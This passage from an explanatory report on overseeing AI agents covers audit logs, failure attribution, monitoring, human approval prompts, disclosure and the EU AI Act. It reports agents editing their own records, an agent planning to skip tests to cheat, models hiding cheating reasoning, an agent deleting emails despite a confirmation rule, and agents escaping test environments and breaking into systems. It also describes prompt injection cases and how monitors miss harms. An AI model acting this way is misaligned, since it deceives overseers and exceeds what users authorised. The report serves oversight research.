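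The company could also recalculate all three codes and present the result as the original. To prevent this, someone else has to hold the final code. For instance, the company's software could send it to the customer after each task. The customer could also use it to detect whether anyone had deleted the last few entries, since the shortened chain would otherwise still look valid.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents edited their own records. A hash chain could have exposed those edits if the final codes had been kept out of the agents' reach, but it would not have exposed any entries that were false when the agents wrote them.

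### What investigators need besides the log

The log shows where the account number came from, but not why nothing stopped the payment. Ezell and colleagues borrow an approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes that can run from a pilot's error back to the airline's practices. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- *System factors* come from how somebody built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and scaffolding.
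- *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, the tools and the information the agent encountered.
- *Cognitive errors* are observable failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

All three causes apply to the purchase, and each would likely need a different fix. The scaffolding allowed payment to an unconfirmed account, the page contained a planted notice, and the sub-agent passed on the account number from that notice as if it were reliable.

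To identify such causes, Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some information in every incident report and keeping more sensitive material for investigators who request it:

| Subject | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A redacted log, or its non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
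| The system | The exact version, public documentation and non-sensitive settings | Training details, changes between versions, and secure access to the system in serious cases |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, instructions and possible actions | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, any errors, and how the agent got access |

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers showed that an email containing hidden commands could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email and the leak. They could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the commands as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway.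 Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

The paper proposes this framework but does not test whether it helps investigators find causes more reliably. Almost a year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still described incident analysis in AI safety as being at an early stage.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers have tested the narrower skill of finding the mistake that caused a task to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts marked the agent responsible and the *decisive* step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels.

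The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2% when it read one step at a time. These were the best average results of the three methods tested. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero at finding the right step.

Even so, across the failures of one system, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use this to choose which component to fix first, although any single diagnosis would be unreliable.

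Several groups have since done better on the same collection, Who&When. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces how each step depends on earlier ones. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from a user's complaint or, if there is none, from the failed result. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asks newer models. The table gives the share of runs in which each approach found the exact step.

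| Study | Approach | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| Rafi and colleagues | Dependencies between steps | 46% | 29% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tracing back from the failure, with five different models | 40–52% | 22–31% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Best of five leading models, asked directly | 52% | 39% |

The last row's percentages correspond to 33 of 63 short runs and 11 of 28 long runs, so its lead on long runs may be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy at this task.

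*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the best result on the whole collection, correctly identifying the agent at fault in 72.3% of cases and the step at fault in 52.7%. Its method maps how each step uses information from earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, and traces where each error came from and what it affected. In one run, an agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12, another misread it at step 16, and the wrong answer appeared at step 19. The map showed that the correct information had been available at step 12, so the method identified step 16 as the source of the error.

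When Deng and colleagues removed the links showing how errors spread but kept the same suspicious steps, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. This is a reason for logs to record where an important fact came from, such as the page that supplied an account number. But even the full method found the right step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 steps or more, and many agents now work for much longer.

### Missing inputs and artificial errors

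The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they had received. Chen and colleagues estimate that, as a result, at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be attributed reliably. Their own collection, TraceElephant, also includes the inputs, the agents' settings and the design of each system. With this fuller record, a model-based investigator found the step responsible for a failure in 30% of cases, compared with 17% from outputs alone, and the agent responsible in 66%, compared with 54%. This supports keeping entry 4 of the purchasing log, although the investigator still got the step wrong in most cases.

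Scores are much higher on tests with artificial errors. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 90.9% of 6,257 failed runs from the Who&When Pro collection. According to *ReCast* (2026), that collection was built by injecting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the runs in which the error caused a failure. This makes the true cause certain, but the injection can leave marks that real errors do not.

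*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found such marks. In one agent system, the written reasoning stopped at the injected error, so picking the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. In another, which supplied just over half of the 6,257 runs, a simple classifier found 95% of the errors from the words of each step's reasoning, although it looked at each step separately and so could not check whether one contradicted an earlier one.

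The program by Duan and colleagues also scores each step separately by its wording, so its 90.9% probably depends heavily on these marks. It scored 27.1% on the natural failures in TraceElephant. Those runs were longer and the program had fewer examples to learn from, which may explain part of the drop, but 27.1% is still the better estimate of how it would perform in a real investigation.

### When people disagree about the cause

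Experts do not always agree on the decisive step either. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each failed run. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120. A program's score on long runs therefore depends partly on whose judgement it matches.

The same log can also support different answers about what caused a failure, depending on how a cause is defined. Under the rule used by Zhang and colleagues, the first decisive mistake in the purchase might be the sub-agent's report of the false account number. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later step if an agent there was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. If the main agent was responsible for confirming new accounts, they would place the failure at the payment. The chain of causes that Ezell and colleagues propose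 is more useful than either rule for deciding what to repair, because it can include both steps.

### Does the written reasoning explain the action?

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is often the easiest part of a log to understand. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. Xu and Gao measured how much such reasoning helps in finding errors. Three leading models that could read it found 56% to 59% of the errors injected into the runs of an agent that plays text games. Without it, their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points.

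An agent's written reasoning can help to locate an error without accurately explaining why the agent acted. Ezell and colleagues cite 2023 research to warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its actions. Training can make this worse, and they also cite a 2025 experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour.

Newer evidence gives more reason for caution. In the replays of the British test, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Its written reasoning that the targets were not real therefore explains the attacks only partly, at best.

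Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the faulty step in a failed run from the internal activity of small models as they processed the run. With one version of the Qwen model, the classifiers were right in 48% of short runs, while the model's own written answers were right in at most 14%. The classifiers had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but the result still suggests that a model's text can leave out information present in its internal activity.

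Investigators can use the reasoning as a lead and test it by running the agent again. For the purchase, they could restore the original inputs, remove the notice from the page and repeat the task several times. If the agent then paid the usual account, the notice was probably the cause, regardless of the reasoning in entry 6. The test requires the complete inputs and the same version of the system, and it may still fail. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, rerunning the agents raised accuracy at finding the step only from 30% to 33%.

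### How long should the records last?

An investigator can't do any of this if the deployer has deleted the log. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they would normally store nothing.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for a default period, which a company can extend if an incident needs investigation. They also suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases through a user's account. An extension helps only if somebody notices the problem before the logs are deleted. For example, if the real supplier first asks for its money after five weeks, a purchase log kept for 30 days will already be gone.

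Logs need to be kept much longer for slow harms, such as those of the biased hiring agent, because the company may have replaced the agent by the time anyone notices the harm. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that logs may have to be kept after an agent is no longer in use. They also note that a user can start a new agent with the same goal and memory as an old one, in which case an investigator would need to combine both agents' logs.

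Keeping every interview transcript for ten years would be expensive and would put applicants' privacy at risk. Where the law allows a choice, an employer could delete the transcripts sooner and keep a smaller record of each decision that includes the criteria, the agent's version, and the characteristics needed to compare groups of applicants. These records could reveal a pattern of bias across thousands of decisions, but they would rarely show why the agent rejected a particular person.

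## Can monitoring and human approval stop an agent in time?

A log can help an investigator explain the misdirected payment, but by then the fraudster has the money. Preventing the loss requires checking the agent's activity as it happens, which Chan and colleagues call *real-time monitoring*. They expect software to do most of it, because agents would act too quickly and too often for people to keep up.

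### What a monitor can look for

Their 2024 paper suggests several things that a monitor could flag:

- *Breaches of clear rules.* An agent uses a forbidden tool, leaks sensitive information or exceeds a usage cap.
- *Anomalies.* An agent does something unusual, such as making dozens of payments when it normally makes two a week.
- *Patterns across many agents.* One agent moving money quickly between accounts may be harmless, but a vast number doing so could crash a market. Prices that rise together could be a sign of collusion. Agent identifiers would help a monitor to work out which agents had dealt with one another.
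- *Unusual influence.* An agent makes a very large transaction, starts many sub-agents or uses a great deal of computing power. This may do no harm in itself, but it would make any failure more damaging.

A deployer could pause a large transaction until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. The purchasing agent's payment of €1,840 might be too small to trigger such a pause.

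A monitor has to decide immediately, so it can catch only problems that are recognisable at that moment. It would be little use against the biased hiring agent, because no single rejection breaks a rule.

Real-time monitoring does not require stored logs. A messaging app's filter, for example, can delete an abusive message without keeping a copy of the conversation. By 2024, some cloud providers offered certain customers language models with no logging, as long as software could monitor for abuse, though Google's version did keep logs for 72 hours. This suits a company with trade secrets, but if the monitor misses something, there will be no record to investigate.

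A monitor that can hold back an action is also much more useful than one that only sends an alert. In the British test, the alert arrived up to three days after the unauthorised behaviour began, and OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an early warning.

### Seven practices from 2023

Monitoring is one of seven practices that Shavit and colleagues proposed for keeping agents safe and accountable:

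| Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Assess suitability | Test the agent on parts of the job, then on the whole job in realistic conditions |
| Limit actions and require approval | Forbid some actions, and ask a person before others, such as large payments that nobody can reverse |
| Set safe defaults | Have the agent assume that users would rather not spend money, and ask when a goal is unclear |
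| Make activity legible | Show the user the agent's reasoning and a list of its actions |
| Monitor automatically | Have a second AI system check the agent's reasoning and actions |
| Make actions attributable | Link the agent to a responsible person or company, at least when the stakes are high |
| Keep the agent interruptible | Let the user stop one type of action or the whole agent, including its sub-agents |

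Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. If an agent is stopped after inviting only two of five people to a meeting, those two may turn up to a meeting that the others don't know about. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two invitees what has happened. They also want the deployer and the compute provider to be able to stop an agent, in case its user cannot or will not.

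Features that let people approve or interrupt an agent's actions have become common. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) reports that coding agents now have approval prompts, permission modes, and lists of allowed and forbidden actions. For agents that operate a computer, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists plan previews, confirmation of risky steps, and ways to pause the agent or take over. Amazon's platform for building agents lets a person change the details of an action as well as approve it, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

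Automatic monitoring has spread more recently. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for most subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent. Attribution is less developed because the standards for identifying agents are still mostly drafts.

An approval rule is dependable only if software outside the model enforces it, and some of these safeguards exist only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

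### How many alarms would be false?

Harmful actions are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks *N* actions, of which a share *p* are harmful. It catches a share *d* of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. Then:

- harmful actions caught = *N* × *p* × *d*
- harmful actions missed = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*)
- false alarms = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f*

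Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured rates for a monitor of this kind. In auto mode, a model checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, biased towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it reasons at length before making a final one.

The full check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of those cases, but it flagged 8.5% of the 10,000 actions.

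The table shows the expected results for 10,000 actions if one in every 1,000 is harmful. That rate is an assumption, because Anthropic does not say how common harmful actions are.

| | Full check | Quick stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 10 | 10 |
| Caught | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Missed | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| False alarms | 40 | 849 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 83% | 99% |

About five in six alarms from the full check would be false, because there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one. If one action in 100 were harmful, only about a third of the alarms would be false, but 17 harmful actions would get through.

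If a person spent half a minute on each alarm, reviewing those from the full check would take about 24 minutes, and reviewing those from the quick stage alone would take about seven hours. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually takes up nobody's time, because the software gives the agent the reason for the block and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The software brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

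The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate, since a sample of 52 is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

Shavit and colleagues warned that a planted instruction could hijack the monitor as well as the agent. Anthropic's checking model therefore receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has read. In the purchasing example, such a monitor could not tell that the account number came from a web page, but it might still block the payment because the employee had never mentioned that account.

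### How developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers about their work with coding agents. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

The developers oversaw agents by setting limits before a task, planning the work with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it appeared. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers had split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, and that it was better to stop it and start again.

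Reviewing was the kind of oversight they discussed most, and they had developed shortcuts for it:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it then did.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another read and approved every line when working on serious software. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations because there was more material than anyone could check. The developers were experienced and their tasks were small, so oversight is probably harder for less experienced people and when agents run for hours.

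### How often do people say yes?

Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

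*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier, attributes the change partly to steadily growing trust. It adds that some users may simply have been changing a default setting that required approval for every action. The interruptions suggest that experienced users were still paying attention, but they don't show how many problems those users missed.

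Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they think harder about plans. But they may also reject a safe plan because it is poorly designed.

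Reviews of finished code show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed agents' code at least ten times. They approved 27.9% of the code in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents may have improved.

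### Can people spot a bad action?

Distinguishing justified trust from carelessness requires a test with known right answers. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

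The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product. But these two facts seem unlikely to explain all of the 75-point gap.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts would help. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine because the harm comes from an earlier step.

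Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
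| The same facts, with their combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The better displays also took at least twice as long as the short description, which is a drawback when an agent asks hundreds of questions. For the misdirected payment, a useful prompt might read, "This account number came from a web page and differs from the one you used last time."

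In Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. When a model chose which actions to show them, people blocked 53.9%.

The model referred all seven actions to a person, but people then approved 46% of them. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. Under most of that group's rules, the assistant had to ask, and people then usually said yes. But some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

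People can miss errors even when they have time to look. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people worked with an agent to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a later study, a new display helped 12 people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. These studies are small, but *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people and found that only 8.6% noticed that a hijacked agent was deceiving them.

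### Is approval just a formality?

Shavit and colleagues feared in 2023 that approval could become a "rubber stamp" if people had to make many decisions quickly. Real failures give this concern some support. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompts did not make clear what the command would do.

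Fatigue is only part of the problem. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The volunteers who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, although they had just 12 requests to judge. Fewer prompts will not help much if people cannot tell from a prompt what is at stake.

One proposed remedy is to ask for human approval only when an action is consequential or irreversible. This saves time, but software has to recognise those actions. Yan built a tool that sorted agents' functions into categories such as spending and deleting. When a user banned a category, the tool failed to block 14% of the functions that belonged in it. An action can also be harmful only because of earlier steps, as with the auditor's file.

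Another option is to *make actions reversible*. Shavit and colleagues argue that if people will review an action only afterwards, it should be easier to undo. Claude Code lets agents edit a project's files without a check partly because developers can review those edits in the project's version history. In the purchasing example, the bank could hold payments to new accounts for a day, but that would help only if somebody noticed the problem within the day. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, can't be undone.

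The best evidence supports letting automated checks decide which actions to block and which to show people. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor to block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of this gap.

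Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its testers' results seem to conflict with this advice unless the review is very different from clicking through prompts, with few decisions, enough time and a clear explanation of the consequences. Human approval seems most likely to work when experts review a few serious actions on systems they run themselves, but none of these experiments tested that.

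## What do deployed agents disclose, and what does the law require?

A company that wants people to review an agent's most serious actions needs to know what the agent can do, how to stop it and how it behaved in tests. Unless the company runs its own tests, it depends on what the developer has published. In February 2026, Staufer and colleagues published a count of the information publicly available about 30 agents at the end of 2025.

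### How the index was made

The researchers used language models to find 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to meet their threshold for agency and show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and suitable for general tasks. This left 12 chat applications, five agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for routine work.

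The index has 45 fields for each agent, on topics such as price, memory, approval rules and safety tests. Seven of the researchers filled in the 1,350 fields from public documents, websites and demonstrations. Each handled particular fields for all 30 agents, which helped keep the judgements consistent, and a second person checked every entry. The researchers didn't test how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only 23% replied, and only four gave substantive comments.

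| What the researchers found in public | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a process for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A general safety framework | 15 |
| A detailed trace of the agent's actions, with its reasoning | 10 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| Stable identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
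| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

A *system card* is a document that describes a system and its safety tests. Only four agents had their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (although a case study in the same paper counts only two). For the other agents, developers published a card only for the underlying model, or none at all. A model's card can't show how an agent built on that model behaves once it has tools, memory and permission to spend money.

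Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56%. The missing share was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot and Manus each had it in only one.

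Some of the information developers do publish is hard to use. HubSpot, which makes a platform for business agents, reported that an outside company had tried to break into its system, but did not describe the method or the results.

### Who can tell that an agent is there?

For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customers who build agents on them.

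Websites also had little information about which visitors were agents. Seven agents had published identifiers, but six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. For 16 agents, the researchers found no clear statement about how the agent treats websites' rules, such as *robots.txt*, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant and need not follow that file. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

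Stopping an agent can also be harder than the count of 20 suggests. Some business platforms offer no way to stop one agent without stopping all of them. Four products that can run on their own, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot's Breeze, had no documented way to stop them.

### Has disclosure improved?

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, covered 67 systems at the end of 2024. Only 13 of them (19%) had a published safety policy, compared with half of the agents in the second edition. Some of this increase may be due to the choice of systems. The second edition favoured large companies, which are more likely to have such policies, while the first included 18 academic projects. This change in selection probably explains why the developers' response rate fell from 36% to 23%, because academic groups had been especially willing to reply.

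Six systems in the first edition (9%) reported external safety evaluations, and three in the second (10%) reported third-party testing. The samples are too different for these figures to show a trend either, but comparisons within each edition are valid. In the first, 70% of systems had public documentation but only 7.5% had published internal safety evaluations. In the second, several agents with published capability scores had no published safety results.

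### What a count of public documents can show

A blank in the index means that the researchers found nothing public. They use a separate label when they could confirm that something did not exist. A developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, but a buyer or regulator can't rely on a test that nobody outside the company can see.

Good documentation doesn't guarantee safety either. Claude Code, with its eight completed fields, is also one of eight products for which the index lists known incidents or security concerns. The index covers only public products, so it would not have included the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. It also describes the market seven months before the EU's disclosure rules took effect, so it cannot show whether those rules have changed anything. Repeating the count with the same criteria would help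 show whether they have.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Existing requirements cover only some of the gaps documented in the index.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover agents?

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to what people use them for, and has no separate category for agents. Its definition of an AI system refers to outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and it is unclear whether clicking a "buy" button counts as one. In November 2025, the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the definition might not cover agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*).

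The European Commission has since answered this question in an online FAQ, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. According to the passage quoted in Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act*, the Act's definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. The FAQ is guidance, and a court could still disagree. But the Commission's reading seems sound, because the Act's definition of an AI system explicitly includes decisions, and a purchasing agent has to decide what to buy before it clicks anything.

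The main duties that bear on visibility and oversight are these (the Act calls the developer of a system its "provider"):

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Developers of systems that interact directly with people | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | Developers of systems that generate content | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
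| Record events automatically and keep the logs | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, or 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products |
| Make human oversight possible, and assign people to it | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

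The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems and the short grace period for marking content.

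### Two agents under the same law

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists tools for recruiting and managing workers, such as software that sorts CVs, as high-risk, so the biased hiring agent would fall into that category. The purchasing agent almost certainly would not, because reordering office supplies is not on the list. Even after December 2027, the Act would not require the software company to log what its purchasing agent did.

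A general-purpose agent can move from one group to the other. If a company uses an assistant to rank job applicants when its developer never meant it for recruitment, the company can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the developer's duties. Many companies may not realise that writing new instructions can have this effect.

The Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. It does not explicitly require an agent's log to include the web pages the agent read, such as the one behind the misdirected payment, or the text it exchanged with its sub-agents.

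Developers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months would be enough for a supplier who complains after five weeks, but examining the hiring agent's bias would require logs from a much longer period, so a company or regulator would have to decide that the system's purpose calls for keeping them longer.

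The oversight rules require that people be able to understand a system, override it and stop it safely. Overseers must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules don't require anyone to approve each action, which is sensible given how badly people did in tests of approval prompts. But they also allow a company to appoint a qualified overseer who has no realistic chance of noticing a problem.

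### A notice for people, but not for machines

The disclosure rule in Article 50 reaches many more agents because it applies whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The Commission's guidance on the article gives agents as an example. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, the notice must appear at the start of the first interaction, unless it is already obvious that the person is dealing with an AI.

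An agent that communicates only with another machine falls outside this rule. If the purchasing agent emailed a supplier's sales representative, the representative should learn that an AI wrote the message. If it ordered through the supplier's website instead, Article 50 would not require anyone to tell the supplier that an agent had placed the order, or the bank that an agent had requested the payment.

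The rule therefore addresses one disclosure gap recorded in the index, the 21 agents with no documented practice of disclosing that they are AI. It does little about the 23 that had published no stable web identifiers. Business platforms may also have to stop leaving disclosure to their customers, because the Act makes the provider responsible for it. But which company counts as the provider may be disputed when a customer assembles an agent from a platform's parts.

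### The Commission's powers over models

Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so rules for a few model developers can affect many products. But those rules cannot replace rules for agents, because a software company does not take on a model developer's duties just by connecting that developer's model to a payment tool.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information and access to a model, run evaluations and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is higher.

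The Commission first used these powers later that month, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the safety questions included how developers let outsiders test their models and how they monitor the models after release.

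OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about the tests in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which is based partly on a Euronews report. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

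On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law in these incidents.

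It has, however, acknowledged that an earlier incident went unreported. In May 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit the report that the AI Act required. This failure may matter as much as any question about the break-ins themselves, because a regulator can hardly investigate an incident it has not heard about.

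### Does the law reach a test in a laboratory?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market, as the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", focused on when a product goes on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions.

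The Commission replies that a developer must assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life, from its main training run onward. On this view, the possible offence is poor risk assessment, and the break-in is evidence of it.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents did reach real systems, but an agent that escapes from a simulation does not fit this definition well.

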